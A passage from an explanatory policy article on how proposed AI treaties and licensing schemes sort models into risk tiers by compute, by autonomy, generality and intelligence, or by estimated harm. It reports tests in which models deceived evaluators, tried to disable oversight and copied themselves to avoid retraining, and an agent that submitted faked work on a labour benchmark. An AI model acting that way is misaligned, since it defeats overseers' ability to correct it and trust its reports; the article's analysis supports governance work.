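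Another remedy is to ban certain abilities in models of any size, as Miotti's treaty and the ControlAI plan do. Such a ban also covers efficient models that fall below the compute threshold. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability too, but settled for limiting compute because a model's abilities are so hard to predict.

### The lines against the models of 2026

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, which has made it hard to tell where the best models fall relative to these thresholds. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used under 10^26 operations. Many of these used considerably less, and some advanced the frontier.

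The same day, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, warned that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss highly capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, but since June it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

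Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP would not have stopped most of the Claude models of 2026, because they were at least ten times below it. The disclosure does not cover every Claude model, and other developers may use more compute. In a LessWrong discussion of the figures, started by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's larger Fable 5.0 took about 3×10^26 FLOP, which is also under the cap. Nesov also guessed that a still larger model, which Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027, might take 1.5×10^27 FLOP. If so, it would be the first model the cap would forbid, about two years after the cap was published.

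By December 2026, the cap would be much weaker than when Aguirre proposed it in March 2025. If what developers can do with a given amount of compute grows sixfold a year, it would grow about 23-fold over that period. If it grows threefold a year, it would grow about 7-fold. To be as strict as it was on publication, the cap would now have to be between 4×10^25 and 1.5×10^26 FLOP. A cap at the lower end of that range would probably forbid some of the Claude models that companies and the public now use.

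Aguirre's accounting rule could make the cap somewhat stricter, because it adds a parent model's compute to the model's own. Anthropic's figures include the later phases of training, as backslashN notes, but that doesn't settle whether they include a parent's compute. Nesov suspects that at least one of the newer Claude models learned partly from a larger one. If a model used 10^26 FLOP of its own and its parent used 3×10^26, Aguirre's rule would put it at 4×10^26, which is still legal but much closer to the cap.

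The thresholds at 10^25 FLOP look better suited to the models of 2026. ControlAI's licence and Aguirre's reporting rule both start there, and McCandlish expects a threshold at that level to bring more Claude models under regulation. A new model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP would exceed a cap of 10^24 by a factor of 50. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 existing models above 10^24 in mid-2025, so by then such a cap would have required developers to go back below the frontier.

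backslashN called the disclosure bad news for any agreement that relies on verifying compute, since covert projects may need fewer chips than the drafters assumed. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. On the figures available, the worry is premature for the present frontier but reasonable for the near future. At 40 percent of their top speed, 10,000 H100s need about 289 days for 10^26 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find a site of that size. After another tenfold gain in efficiency, which takes 1.3 years at the faster rate, 1,000 chips would do, and the searchers might miss them.

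One response would be to limit the result of training instead of the computation. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. A limit on loss would not loosen when algorithms improved, because a more efficient model would reach it sooner. Developers can also measure loss during training.

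Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks. Loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later phase in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A company could therefore train a model up to the limit and then keep making it more capable this way. An international treaty would also need a shared test text. OpenAI measured loss on its own private code, but companies could compare their results only if they all used the same text and none of their models had seen it in training.

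## How does sorting by autonomy, generality and intelligence work?

A company can measure compute and pretraining loss while it trains a model, but it can't tell from either what people will be able to do with the finished system. The Aguirre–FLI scheme therefore sorts most systems by how many of three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) are strong. A system with no strong properties belongs to Risk Tier 0 (RT-0), and systems with one, two or three belong to RT-1, RT-2 and RT-3 respectively.

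### The three properties

The Future of Life Institute published the definitions in February 2025, and Aguirre repeated them a month later with one important change, to the definition of autonomy.

In the February version, a system has strong autonomy if it can perform tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without significant human oversight or intervention. Driverless cars, robots and financial trading bots qualify, but GPT-4 and image classifiers do not. In March, Aguirre extended the definition to any system that "can easily be made to perform" such tasks.

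A system has strong generality if it has a wide range of uses, performs tasks it was not deliberately trained for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. The examples are GPT-4 and MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and many video games. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is too specialised to qualify, as are driverless cars and image generators.

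To qualify as having strong intelligence, a specialised system needs to match human experts only at the tasks it does best, whereas a general system must match them across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, MuZero and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 qualify, but GPT-4 and Apple's voice assistant Siri do not.

The standard for specialised systems is easy to meet. A chess app on a phone plays better than any grandmaster, so it has strong intelligence and belongs to RT-1. GPT-4, which is useful for far more things, also belongs there because of its generality. Aguirre's version makes the duties at RT-1 depend on risk and use, so a regulator could leave the chess app alone.

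The top tier, RT-4, contains every system that exceeds either of the two compute caps, regardless of how many of the three properties it has. Aguirre's table is slightly ambiguous about this. It describes RT-4 as any model that "also exceeds" a cap, which could mean that only systems already in RT-3 can enter it. But elsewhere the essay applies the caps to all AI models, and the Future of Life Institute's table mentions only compute. A weather model trained with 2×10^27 FLOP would therefore be in RT-4, even if it could only forecast the weather.

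### Why count them?

The argument for counting the properties is that people keep some control over a system as long as it lacks one of them. If it lacks autonomy, nothing happens until a person acts on its answers. If it lacks generality, it stays within its field. Aguirre points out that a top chess program may find moves nobody could have predicted, but it will only play chess. If it lacks intelligence, people can outdo it and will probably notice its mistakes.

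Aguirre thinks only humans currently combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence, which is why software has so far taken over tasks but not whole jobs. A system that had all three could replace the people who operate it, and it might also escape their control. If a company told such a system to make as much money as possible, acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off would help with that goal, as they would with almost any other. The system would have the knowledge to find ways of doing both and the competence to succeed, and it could take every step without a person's consent.

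Aguirre supports this with tests in which existing models deceived their evaluators, tried to disable oversight or copied themselves elsewhere to avoid retraining. But the models in those tests were, as Aguirre notes, relatively passive. If systems with at most two strong properties already behave this way, a missing property is a weaker safeguard than Aguirre assumes. A defender of counting properties can reply that such systems could not have got far on their own outside a test. That is reasonable for early 2025, but it means that the lower tiers are safe because the systems in them are weak, and that safety could disappear as they improve.

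Aguirre also does not claim that every system below RT-3 is safe. The essay compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. Either can maim its owner, but people know how to handle a chainsaw.

### The published cases

The Future of Life Institute classified three systems. It placed AlphaFold in RT-1 because AlphaFold surpasses every human at its one task but is neither general nor autonomous. GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of GPT-4, is also in RT-1. It was general enough to answer questions, write text and help with simple code, but it was inaccurate and reasoned poorly. The institute placed o3 in RT-2 because the model was as general as its predecessors and could also answer science questions at a doctoral level.

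The other entries in the table follow from the definitions and their examples.

| System | Strong autonomy | Strong generality | Strong intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | No | No | No | RT-0 |
| GPT-3 | No | Yes | No | RT-1 |
| GPT-4 | No | Yes | No | RT-1 |
| AlphaFold | No | No | Yes | RT-1 |
| Driverless car | Yes | No | If it drives as well as an expert | RT-1 or RT-2 |
| MuZero | No | Yes | Yes | RT-2 |
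| o3 | No | Yes | Yes | RT-2 |

Two of these results are odd. MuZero, which only plays games, shares a tier with o3. It makes its moves without human help, but its autonomy does not count as strong because a move in a video game is hardly an action in the real world. A driverless car moves up a tier when it becomes a better, and therefore safer, driver. This is because the definition of intelligence measures skill, and for a specialised machine more skill often means fewer accidents.

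### A frontier agent of late 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to all users on 9 November 2026. It is clearly general, since the same model writes software, analyses finances and works on physics problems.

Good evidence of AI's autonomy comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. The test has 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July results, the median project had taken a human professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must complete the whole job itself. Human reviewers then compare its work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

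When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects to this standard. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 percent in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 at high effort. The definition of strong autonomy requires a system to be able to perform long tasks alone, even if it doesn't finish every one, and Fable 5.2 evidently can. During testing, it also converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, which took 30 hours.

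It is harder to judge whether the model meets the intelligence criterion. Anthropic reports that it solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch, which supports a yes. But on the Remote Labor Index, it fell short of a professional in almost 59 percent of the projects.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on their own work at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress. They gave the models tasks such as graphic design and planning a research project, and judged the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with the newer models and found that none of the six met the standard for an Epoch employee.

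Mollick (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Mollick defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. Its abilities are uneven, and it remains well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

Yet strong intelligence requires less than Mollick's standard. A general system has to match experts across "a broad range of tasks", which need not mean most tasks, let alone every part of a job. The Future of Life Institute credited o3 with strong intelligence largely for its reasoning and its answers to science questions, and Fable 5.2 has done far more. If o3 qualifies, so does Fable 5.2, which then has three strong properties and belongs in RT-3.

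Both tables use the word "AGI" for RT-3, and it makes more sense to read it as a name for any system with all three strong properties than as "full" AGI. Elsewhere in the essay, Aguirre says full AGI must do essentially everything the human mind can do, at or above the level of top experts. No product on sale in 2026 meets that standard, so a company might object that Fable 5.2 is not AGI and that RT-3 does not cover it. But if RT-3 were limited to full AGI, a system with all three strong properties that fell short of the standard would fit no tier.

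RT-3 would then probably include other ordinary commercial models. Anthropic puts Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21 percent on the Remote Labor Index, half of Fable 5.2's result but well above that of July's best agent. Both models are general and can work alone for hours. Their expertise is more debatable, but they would pass if o3 did. The tier that requires official approval before training would apply to the next version of products that anyone can already buy, although in early 2025 it looked like a rule for future systems.

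The Epoch results suggest that these products cannot yet replace the people who use them, and replacement was half of the reason for treating RT-3 so severely. Someone who shares Aguirre's fears could still say that the tiers are working as intended. Either the line for strong intelligence is too low, or the count now gives an early warning. The two texts don't provide a way to decide which, because they never define how broad "a broad range of tasks" is.

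The word "expert" is also a problem. Aguirre criticises the phrase "human-level AI" because people differ enormously in ability and an AI may be far better than people at one task and far worse at another. The same criticism applies to "human expert-level performance", so a regulator would have to choose the tasks, the experts and the pass mark.

Testing would also be expensive because it would need human reviewers. 新智元 reports that when the Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human reviewers with AI ones, they overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, which a reviewer could discover only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry. A regulator who relied on automated grading might well place a system in RT-3 based on work it had not done.

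### Yes-or-no answers to questions of degree

Aguirre and the Future of Life Institute both acknowledge that autonomy, generality and intelligence vary by degree. Aguirre describes a spectrum from passive tools to autonomous agents, and the Institute draws the three properties as overlapping circles, with risk roughly falling as a system gets further from the centre. The count instead uses a sharp cutoff for each property.

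Invented scores can illustrate the drawback of this sorting. Suppose a regulator rated each property from 0 to 10 and called a score of 7 or more strong. An agent that scored 6 on all three would be in RT-0, free of any requirement, while a chess app with 10 for intelligence and 1 for the other two would be in RT-1. If the danger comes from the combination, multiplying the scores would be more natural. The agent then gets 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 and the chess app 10 × 1 × 1 = 10, which reverses their order. An expert system that only answers questions, with 9 for generality, 9 for intelligence and 1 for autonomy, gets 81, yet it would be in RT-2, two tiers above the agent.

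Nobody can reliably score a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence, and multiplying the scores would produce a figure that looked more precise than it was. Yes-or-no questions let a company and a regulator argue in plain language. They also limit the effect of mistakes, since a wrong answer on one property moves a system by only one tier.

A middle category would reduce the problem, and Aguirre's essay already contains a basis for one. Its proposed liability rules would exempt developers from the strictest treatment if their system is "weak", "narrow" or "passive". A passive system must be very limited in its ability to take actions or carry out complex tasks without direct human control, even after modest modification. Many systems would be neither passive nor strongly autonomous, such as an assistant that can book a flight unaided but loses track of a week-long project. Its developer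 would not qualify for the exemption for passive systems, but the tier table would not take the assistant's autonomy into account.

The three properties also tend to rise together. Aguirre concedes this in a footnote: pushing any one of them very hard tends to increase the others, and it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily turn into an autonomous one. Some arithmetic from the same essay shows why. If a task has 20 steps and a system gets each step right 97 percent of the time, it completes the whole task in

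0.97^20 ≈ 0.54,

or about 54 percent of attempts. For a task of 100 steps the figure is 5 percent. If the developer improves the system so that it gets 99.5 percent of steps right, it completes the longer task 61 percent of the time. The developer has only made the system more accurate, which is a gain in intelligence, but people can now leave it alone with a much longer job.

The middle tiers may therefore be less stable than they look. A developer might register a system in RT-2, as an expert that only answers questions, and discover after further training that it can act on its own. To keep the properties separate, Aguirre suggests that developers could either deliberately limit a system's ability to plan ahead or build "oracles" that avoid questions about what actions to take. Either approach would make the product less useful to customers who want work done for them, so a developer would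 need a strong incentive, such as the lighter rules of a lower tier.

### Autonomy that arrives after release

Sometimes a system becomes autonomous without further training. A separate program can call a language model repeatedly, feed it the results of its last step, and give it access to a browser and other software. Aguirre estimated a 90 percent chance that developers would bring AI to human level at pursuing goals by combining existing models with known techniques of this kind.

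The Remote Labor Index illustrates how much such a program can matter. In the July tests, according to 新智元, one agent did the work while a second reviewed it as a demanding client would, sending it back for correction until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety credits this arrangement with turning a larger budget into better work. Anyone with access to the models could build something similar.

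The February definition depends on what a system "is able to" do, so a developer could submit a model without agent software, have it classified as lacking autonomy and leave customers to add the software. Aguirre's extension to what a system "can easily be made to" do closes most of this gap. A regulator would then have to test the model with the best available agent software.

But some of the old examples don't clearly fit the new wording. OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent built on a version of o3, in the same month that the Future of Life Institute put o3 in RT-2. Aguirre describes Deep Research as performing general research autonomously. If so, people could easily make o3 autonomous, and under the March wording it belonged in RT-3 from the start. GPT-4 remains on the March list of systems without strong autonomy, although hobbyists had been running it in agent programs such as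 AutoGPT since 2023. One possible defense of that entry is that GPT-4 made too many mistakes to complete long tasks, even with tools.

"Easily" also needs a definition. Most cases will fall somewhere between a weekend's work by a hobbyist, which is easy, and a year's work by fifty engineers, which isn't. A workable rule might give testers a fixed budget of money and expert time to try to make the model autonomous. It would also have to provide for retesting, because new agent software can make an old model more capable.

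A finer scale of autonomy might help with some of this. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines five levels by the user's role: operator (level 1), collaborator (level 2), consultant (level 3), approver (level 4) and observer (level 5).

The essay illustrates the levels by giving the same agent the same request at each one, a report that requires reading and data analysis. At level 1 the user plans the work and opens the browser, while the agent suggests search terms or completes lines of code. At level 2 the agent drafts a plan, the two divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time. At level 3 the agent plans and does the work, asking the user for advice as it goes. The user can comment or pause the agent but can no longer simply take over.

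Levels 4 and 5 would count as strong autonomy under almost any reading of the Aguirre–FLI definition, because the user does little more than approve or watch. Level 3 is debatable because the user's regular advice may not amount to "significant human oversight". A regulator could at least use this scale to specify which levels count as strong autonomy.

The two approaches define autonomy differently. In the essay, autonomy is the designer's decision and is separate from capability. The model and its tools stay the same from level 1 to level 5, and only the user's role changes. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must ask before each action, and a simple agent that performs calculations in the background all day has high autonomy. Aguirre's definition also requires complex tasks or actions, so the calculating agent would not qualify.

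The essay's view is convincing for a product as sold, because designers do choose how often an agent asks for permission. But a licensing authority must also consider that a customer may be able to switch those requests off. The essay proposes that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves. Customers could learn from a level 2 certificate what they were buying, but under Aguirre's March wording the certificate would not keep the agent out of RT-3 if changing one setting could take it to level 5.

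Other measures use the difficulty of the work instead of the user's role. One is the time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the longest tasks a system can manage. A regulator could use it to define strong autonomy as, say, the ability to complete tasks that would take a person a full working day. This measure assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for AI, but 新智元 reports that the assumption holds in programming and fails on the Remote Labor Index. A threshold in hours might therefore suit a coding agent but misjudge one that designs buildings.

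### Danger without all three

The argument for counting properties concerns systems that replace people or escape their control. It applies much less well to misuse, because a malicious user can supply whatever the system lacks. For example, an AI system that knew as much as the best virologists but only answered questions about viruses would have strong intelligence without autonomy or generality. The count would put it in RT-1, with AlphaFold and the chess app, even though it could help someone start an epidemic.

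Aguirre acknowledges this in a footnote, writing that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. As a precedent, Aguirre cites the special provisions for biology in the 2023 American executive order, since rescinded. The order set a reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. Aguirre would also forbid some systems regardless of their tier, including those that replicate themselves and those designed to escape confinement.

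The table of tiers omits both exceptions, so a legislator who copied only the table would place no requirements on the virology system during training.

Anthropic already treats biology and cybersecurity separately from other subjects. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in those two fields, and Anthropic gives Mythos only to organisations that apply for access. Sorting by autonomy, generality and intelligence would rate the two the same. Aguirre advises regulators to assume that people will remove any safeguard they can. That assumption would further narrow the difference between the two versions, at least for models that people can download and modify. If a model stays on its developer's servers, the safeguards may hold, and then the version with fewer of them is clearly more dangerous.

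Moving the virology system up a tier would correct the most obvious mistake, but officials would have to judge how much harm a system could help someone do, which they cannot learn by counting its properties. Aguirre does not specify how far up such a system should go, or which other subjects deserve the same treatment.

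## How do schemes based on judged risk draw their lines?

In the CIGI convention, Cass-Beggs and colleagues sort AI systems by estimated risk, which they define as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. The rules get stricter as the risk grows. Each of the four tiers has two names, one in the summary and one in the main text.

| Tier | Name in the summary | Name in the main text | Rule |
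|---|---|---|---|
| One | Low risk | Negligible | No common international rules |
| Two | Higher risk | Manageable | Licence required, under common standards |
| Three | Very high risk | Tolerable | Joint laboratory only |
| Four | Extreme risk | Unacceptable | Forbidden until better safeguards exist |

The tier names in the summary describe the amount of risk, while those in the main text describe how acceptable that risk is, so tier three is "very high risk" in the summary and "tolerable" in the main text.

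Only risks to global public safety count. Cass-Beggs and colleagues are mainly concerned about people using AI as a weapon and about AI systems escaping human control, which in the worst case could kill billions. A hiring program that discriminates against women or a driverless car that occasionally kills a pedestrian would therefore be in tier one, and each country could regulate it as it liked.

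Companies would have a strong reason to keep their products in tier one, because everyone involved in developing or using a tier-two system needs a licence. Read literally, this includes every customer of a chatbot in that tier.

### What "tolerable" and "unacceptable" mean

The convention gives no figure for any of its boundaries, so Scholefield and colleagues call the "tolerable" threshold qualitative. Cass-Beggs and colleagues confine tier three to a joint laboratory because competing companies and countries may cut corners on safety. This suggests that a tolerable risk is one the world could accept if companies and countries weren't competing and if the global benefits justified it. A risk is unacceptable if existing safeguards can't reduce it to that level.

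A system's tier therefore depends on both the system and the state of safety research. Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe two possible futures. If AI advances slowly and researchers learn to control it, few or no systems would need the laboratory, and none would be forbidden. If AI advances quickly and nobody finds a reliable way to control it, companies would lose access to many of the most advanced systems, and even the laboratory would hold back from the most powerful ones.

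A political council would set the boundaries, and a scientific commission would estimate the risk of each type of system and update its estimates as evidence came in. This division is sensible because scientists can estimate the chance of a disaster but have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept.

The convention suggests that the council look to other dangerous industries for its part of the work, such as nuclear power, where the chance of severe damage to a reactor core must typically stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. Copying that figure would be a mistake, because a damaged core doesn't necessarily hurt anyone outside the plant, while the convention is concerned with events that could kill millions.

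A better model is a British nuclear rule described in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper the convention cites. Under this rule, the risk that a plant kills a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Many industries use two such limits and require operators in between to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The British rule uses much the same vocabulary as the convention, but it gives numbers that an operator can check a plant against.

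### From a word to a rule

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, June 2025), a memo that came out of a meeting of experts at Oxford, concerns AI risk management in general, not a treaty. It defines risk tiers as categories of expected harm that specify in advance how a developer or regulator will respond. Ideally, each boundary would take the form "X% chance of Y harm", with the harm measured in lives or money.

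Setting the boundaries in advance matters because a company that has already spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable. Verbal labels make it easy to reach that conclusion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a company policy with "High" and "Critical" levels for giving minimal detail on how the company determines the severity and probability of harm.

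Caputo and colleagues want developers to forecast a system's abilities before training, test it at intervals during training, and assess it again before release. Its tier could also change later, for example if somebody discovered a way around its safeguards. Because every estimate contains errors, they add a safety buffer to keep borderline systems from being placed in a lower tier. The buffer grows with measurement uncertainty and with the severity of the tier.

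Here is how this might work under the CIGI convention. All the numbers are invented. Suppose the council measures risk in expected deaths a year, which is the number of people an event would kill multiplied by its yearly probability. It sets the boundaries between the four tiers at 0.1, 10 and 1,000. A company wants to train a model, and the commission estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody will use it to kill 50,000 people. The expected harm is

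0.001 × 50,000 = 50 deaths a year,

which puts the model in tier three, where the company may not build it. The company then proposes safeguards that would stop nine attacks out of ten. This reduces the expected harm to 5, so the company could apply for a licence in tier two. But the commission doubts that the safeguards will work so well, and triples the figure as a buffer. At 15, the model is back in tier three. The company can now either strengthen the safeguards or provide better evidence that they work, so that the commission accepts a smaller buffer.

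The boundaries in this example apply to one model at a time. Fifty models with an expected harm of 9 deaths each would all be in tier two, although their combined expected harm would be 450 deaths. Caputo and colleagues point out more generally that society bears the risk from all companies at once. American regulators of rocket launches dealt with a similar problem, as Koessler and colleagues report. They used to limit the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast separately, at 30 in a million each, but later replaced these limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined.

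### Where the numbers run out

Expected harm is least useful for the worst outcomes, because nobody can tell apart the very small probabilities that would decide a model's tier. An event that killed all 8 billion people would reach the invented boundary of 1,000 expected deaths at a probability of 1 in 8 million a year. A model would therefore belong in tier four if its chance of escaping control and destroying humanity were 1 in 800,000 a year, but in tier three if that chance were 1 in 80 million.

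Caputo and colleagues concede that the severity of a loss of control is hard to estimate. Where a risk can't be quantified, they would have experts describe a representative disaster. A system that could cause all of it would go in the top tier, and one that could cause only parts of it would go in a lower tier. If even this proved impossible, the tiers would be based on what a system can do. This is a serious limitation for the CIGI convention, because loss of control is one of the two dangers it is mainly meant to prevent.

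The risk from cyberattacks is easier to estimate, since they are frequent and victims often report them. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to express AI companies' verbal thresholds as expected harm. They multiplied the number of attempted attacks a year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage a successful attack does, then subtracted the damage that would occur without AI. The method produced usable but very uncertain figures for cyberattacks. The existing damage they started from could be anywhere between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year, and they had to choose many of the other inputs themselves. The evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support a threshold.

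They also found that the same model can pose an unacceptable risk if the public has access to it and an acceptable one if only its developer does. A scheme based on judged risk can therefore put Claude Fable 5.2 and the less restricted Mythos 5.2 in different tiers, which a scheme that counts autonomy, generality and intelligence can't do. But a regulator has to estimate how well the restrictions work, and developers seldom publish the data needed for that.

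### The ICT4Peace layers

Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, published in July 2026 by the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, avoids most of these estimates by asking governments to agree on much less. The paper takes bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis as its model. Governments agreed on common standards, including extra capital and closer supervision, for banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system, and otherwise kept their own banking rules. They identified these banks partly by size and partly by judging, for example, how closely each was connected to others and how easily another bank could replace it.

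Stauffacher proposes three layers of AI governance. The first is a binding international agreement on loss of control and on the use of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. The second is voluntary cooperation on technical matters, such as shared testing methods and a common format for incident reports. The third leaves each country to make its own rules on everything else, including content, data and industrial policy.

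These layers sort rules rather than AI systems, so they are not licensing tiers. A single model could fall under all three, with its developer bound by safety duties, reporting incidents in the common format and following national rules on content. The paper doesn't propose licences either. It does separate the AI systems that the binding agreement covers from those it leaves out, so it would have two tiers by the rule used for the blueprints.

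The binding agreement would apply to models that exceed a compute threshold of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP and also show abilities "well beyond the prior state of the art". It would not cover a model below the threshold, however dangerous, and according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. The second condition compares a model with earlier ones, so on a strict reading the agreement would cover the first company to build a model that could design a new virus, but not a competitor that matched it a year later.

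The comparison with banks also has a weakness, because supervisors can study an existing bank's accounts but can't observe a model's abilities until it is at least partly trained. The binding rules might therefore apply too late to prevent a dangerous training run, whereas the CIGI convention would also classify proposed systems.

Stauffacher wants the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI to review the threshold regularly. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) argues that the panel needs a systematic method, ideally one it can repeat every year, because governments otherwise couldn't tell whether their policies were reducing the risk.

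### When governments disagree

The best argument for judged risk is that it is based on the harm itself. Better algorithms can bring a dangerous model below a compute threshold, but its risk tier would stay the same. Koessler and colleagues add that a common unit such as expected deaths lets regulators treat different dangers consistently. It also leaves developers free to find cheaper ways to reduce those dangers.

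But rival governments can dispute every estimate. In the invented example, suppose scientists in a second country put the yearly chance of the attack at 1 in 100,000, and scientists in a third put it at 1 in 20. Without safeguards, the expected harm is 0.5 deaths a year by the second country's estimate and 2,500 by the third's. The commission's own figure was 50, so the same model could be in tier two, three or four.

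When the science is uncertain, the CIGI convention says that the commission should produce a reasonable range of estimates and that the most cautious one should guide the decision. Cass-Beggs and colleagues hope that this will encourage developers to improve the science. In this example, the model would be forbidden if 1 in 20 counted as a reasonable estimate. A government that wanted to stop a rival's project would then need only one respectable scientist to give a high estimate of the risk. Governments can also argue about how much compute a project used, but inspectors can often settle that by examining chips and records.

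Even if governments agreed on the probability, they might disagree on whether it is tolerable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the limits that regulators set for accidents killing 1,000 people. Under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, such an accident is unacceptable if its yearly probability exceeds 1 in 10,000. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion, 100,000 times stricter. The difference in activities may explain part of the gap, but these are two friendly countries regulating familiar technologies.

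Governments could also disagree about the baseline for measuring risk. For a danger that exists without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the risk that a new model adds. If the baseline includes models that competitors have already released, each new model may seem to add very little risk. Rival countries could then each defend a reckless project by pointing to the other's.

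Secrecy makes all these disputes harder to settle. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, examines an Anthropic risk report that relies substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's own tests. METR could ask Anthropic questions and read a draft of an internal review. A foreign government would probably want at least as much access before it accepted that a rival's model belonged in a lower tier, and the developer's government might refuse it on security grounds.

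The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* argues that the major powers are beginning to agree about the most catastrophic dangers of AI. This agreement could help them choose which harms a treaty should cover, but it is much less help in deciding whether a particular model has a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one.

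*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) notes that specific figures, unlike labels such as "high risk", let experts find exactly where they disagree. In the invented example, all three groups of scientists accept the estimate of 50,000 deaths and differ only about the probability. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing such an estimate among several assessors, each judging one step of an attack. This would make it harder for anyone to steer the result, though the assessors would still have few past incidents to learn from.

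For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues don't recommend relying on risk estimates alone. They would use compute to identify models that need a closer look, and tests of a model's abilities as the main trigger for safety measures. Risk estimates would help regulators decide which test results should count as too dangerous. Anterola and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for cyberattacks, with a test result as the trigger. That trigger would stand even if their damage figures turned out to be wrong.

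Using agreed tests in a treaty would let governments argue about risk when they chose or revised the tests, instead of every time a company proposed a model. The tests would need regular revision because they could become outdated. The CIGI convention would allow this approach, since its commission may use both tests of dangerous abilities and training compute to estimate risk.

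## What must a developer do at each tier?

A developer's duties depend on the tier in which a regulator places its system. In the blueprints, these duties range from none to providing a mathematical proof. Developers must meet some of them before training starts and others only before release.

| Duty | What the developer submits | When | If the authority says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | – | – |
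| Registration | Notice of the project, often with its compute | Before training | The authority has no power to refuse |
| Audit | Access to the model, and sometimes to offices and staff | Before release, or at intervals during development | The developer must hold back the model or pause the work |
| Safety case | An argument, with evidence, that the risk is below a set level | Usually before release | The developer may not release the model |
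| Advance approval | A safety plan, or the training code and data | Before training | Training may not start |
| Formal proof | A mathematical proof that the system meets a specification | Before release | The developer may not release the model |

Only the first version of the Aguirre–FLI scheme uses all six. The MIRI agreement goes straight from imposing no duty to requiring advance approval, while the Conditional treaty relies mainly on audits.

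### Registration and audits

The developer of an RT-2 system, which is strong in two of autonomy, generality and intelligence, must register it with a national authority before training. Aguirre also proposes that companies register every training run above 10^25 FLOP, whatever its tier, and report their compute each quarter. Companies could submit well-documented estimates at first, but would later have to supply cryptographic records that are hard to fake. Registration lets officials know which projects exist and which may have heavier duties, but it doesn't let them stop a project.

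The Conditional treaty would require every developer above its compute threshold to undergo three kinds of audit, and an audit can stop a project. In a model audit, the auditors test what the model can do and try to break its safeguards (red-teaming). Auditors with black-box access can only question the model as a customer would, while white-box access lets them examine its internal numbers and retrain it, for instance to check whether it still has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use. Scholefield and colleagues want public auditors to have white-box access or something close to it, at intervals throughout development.

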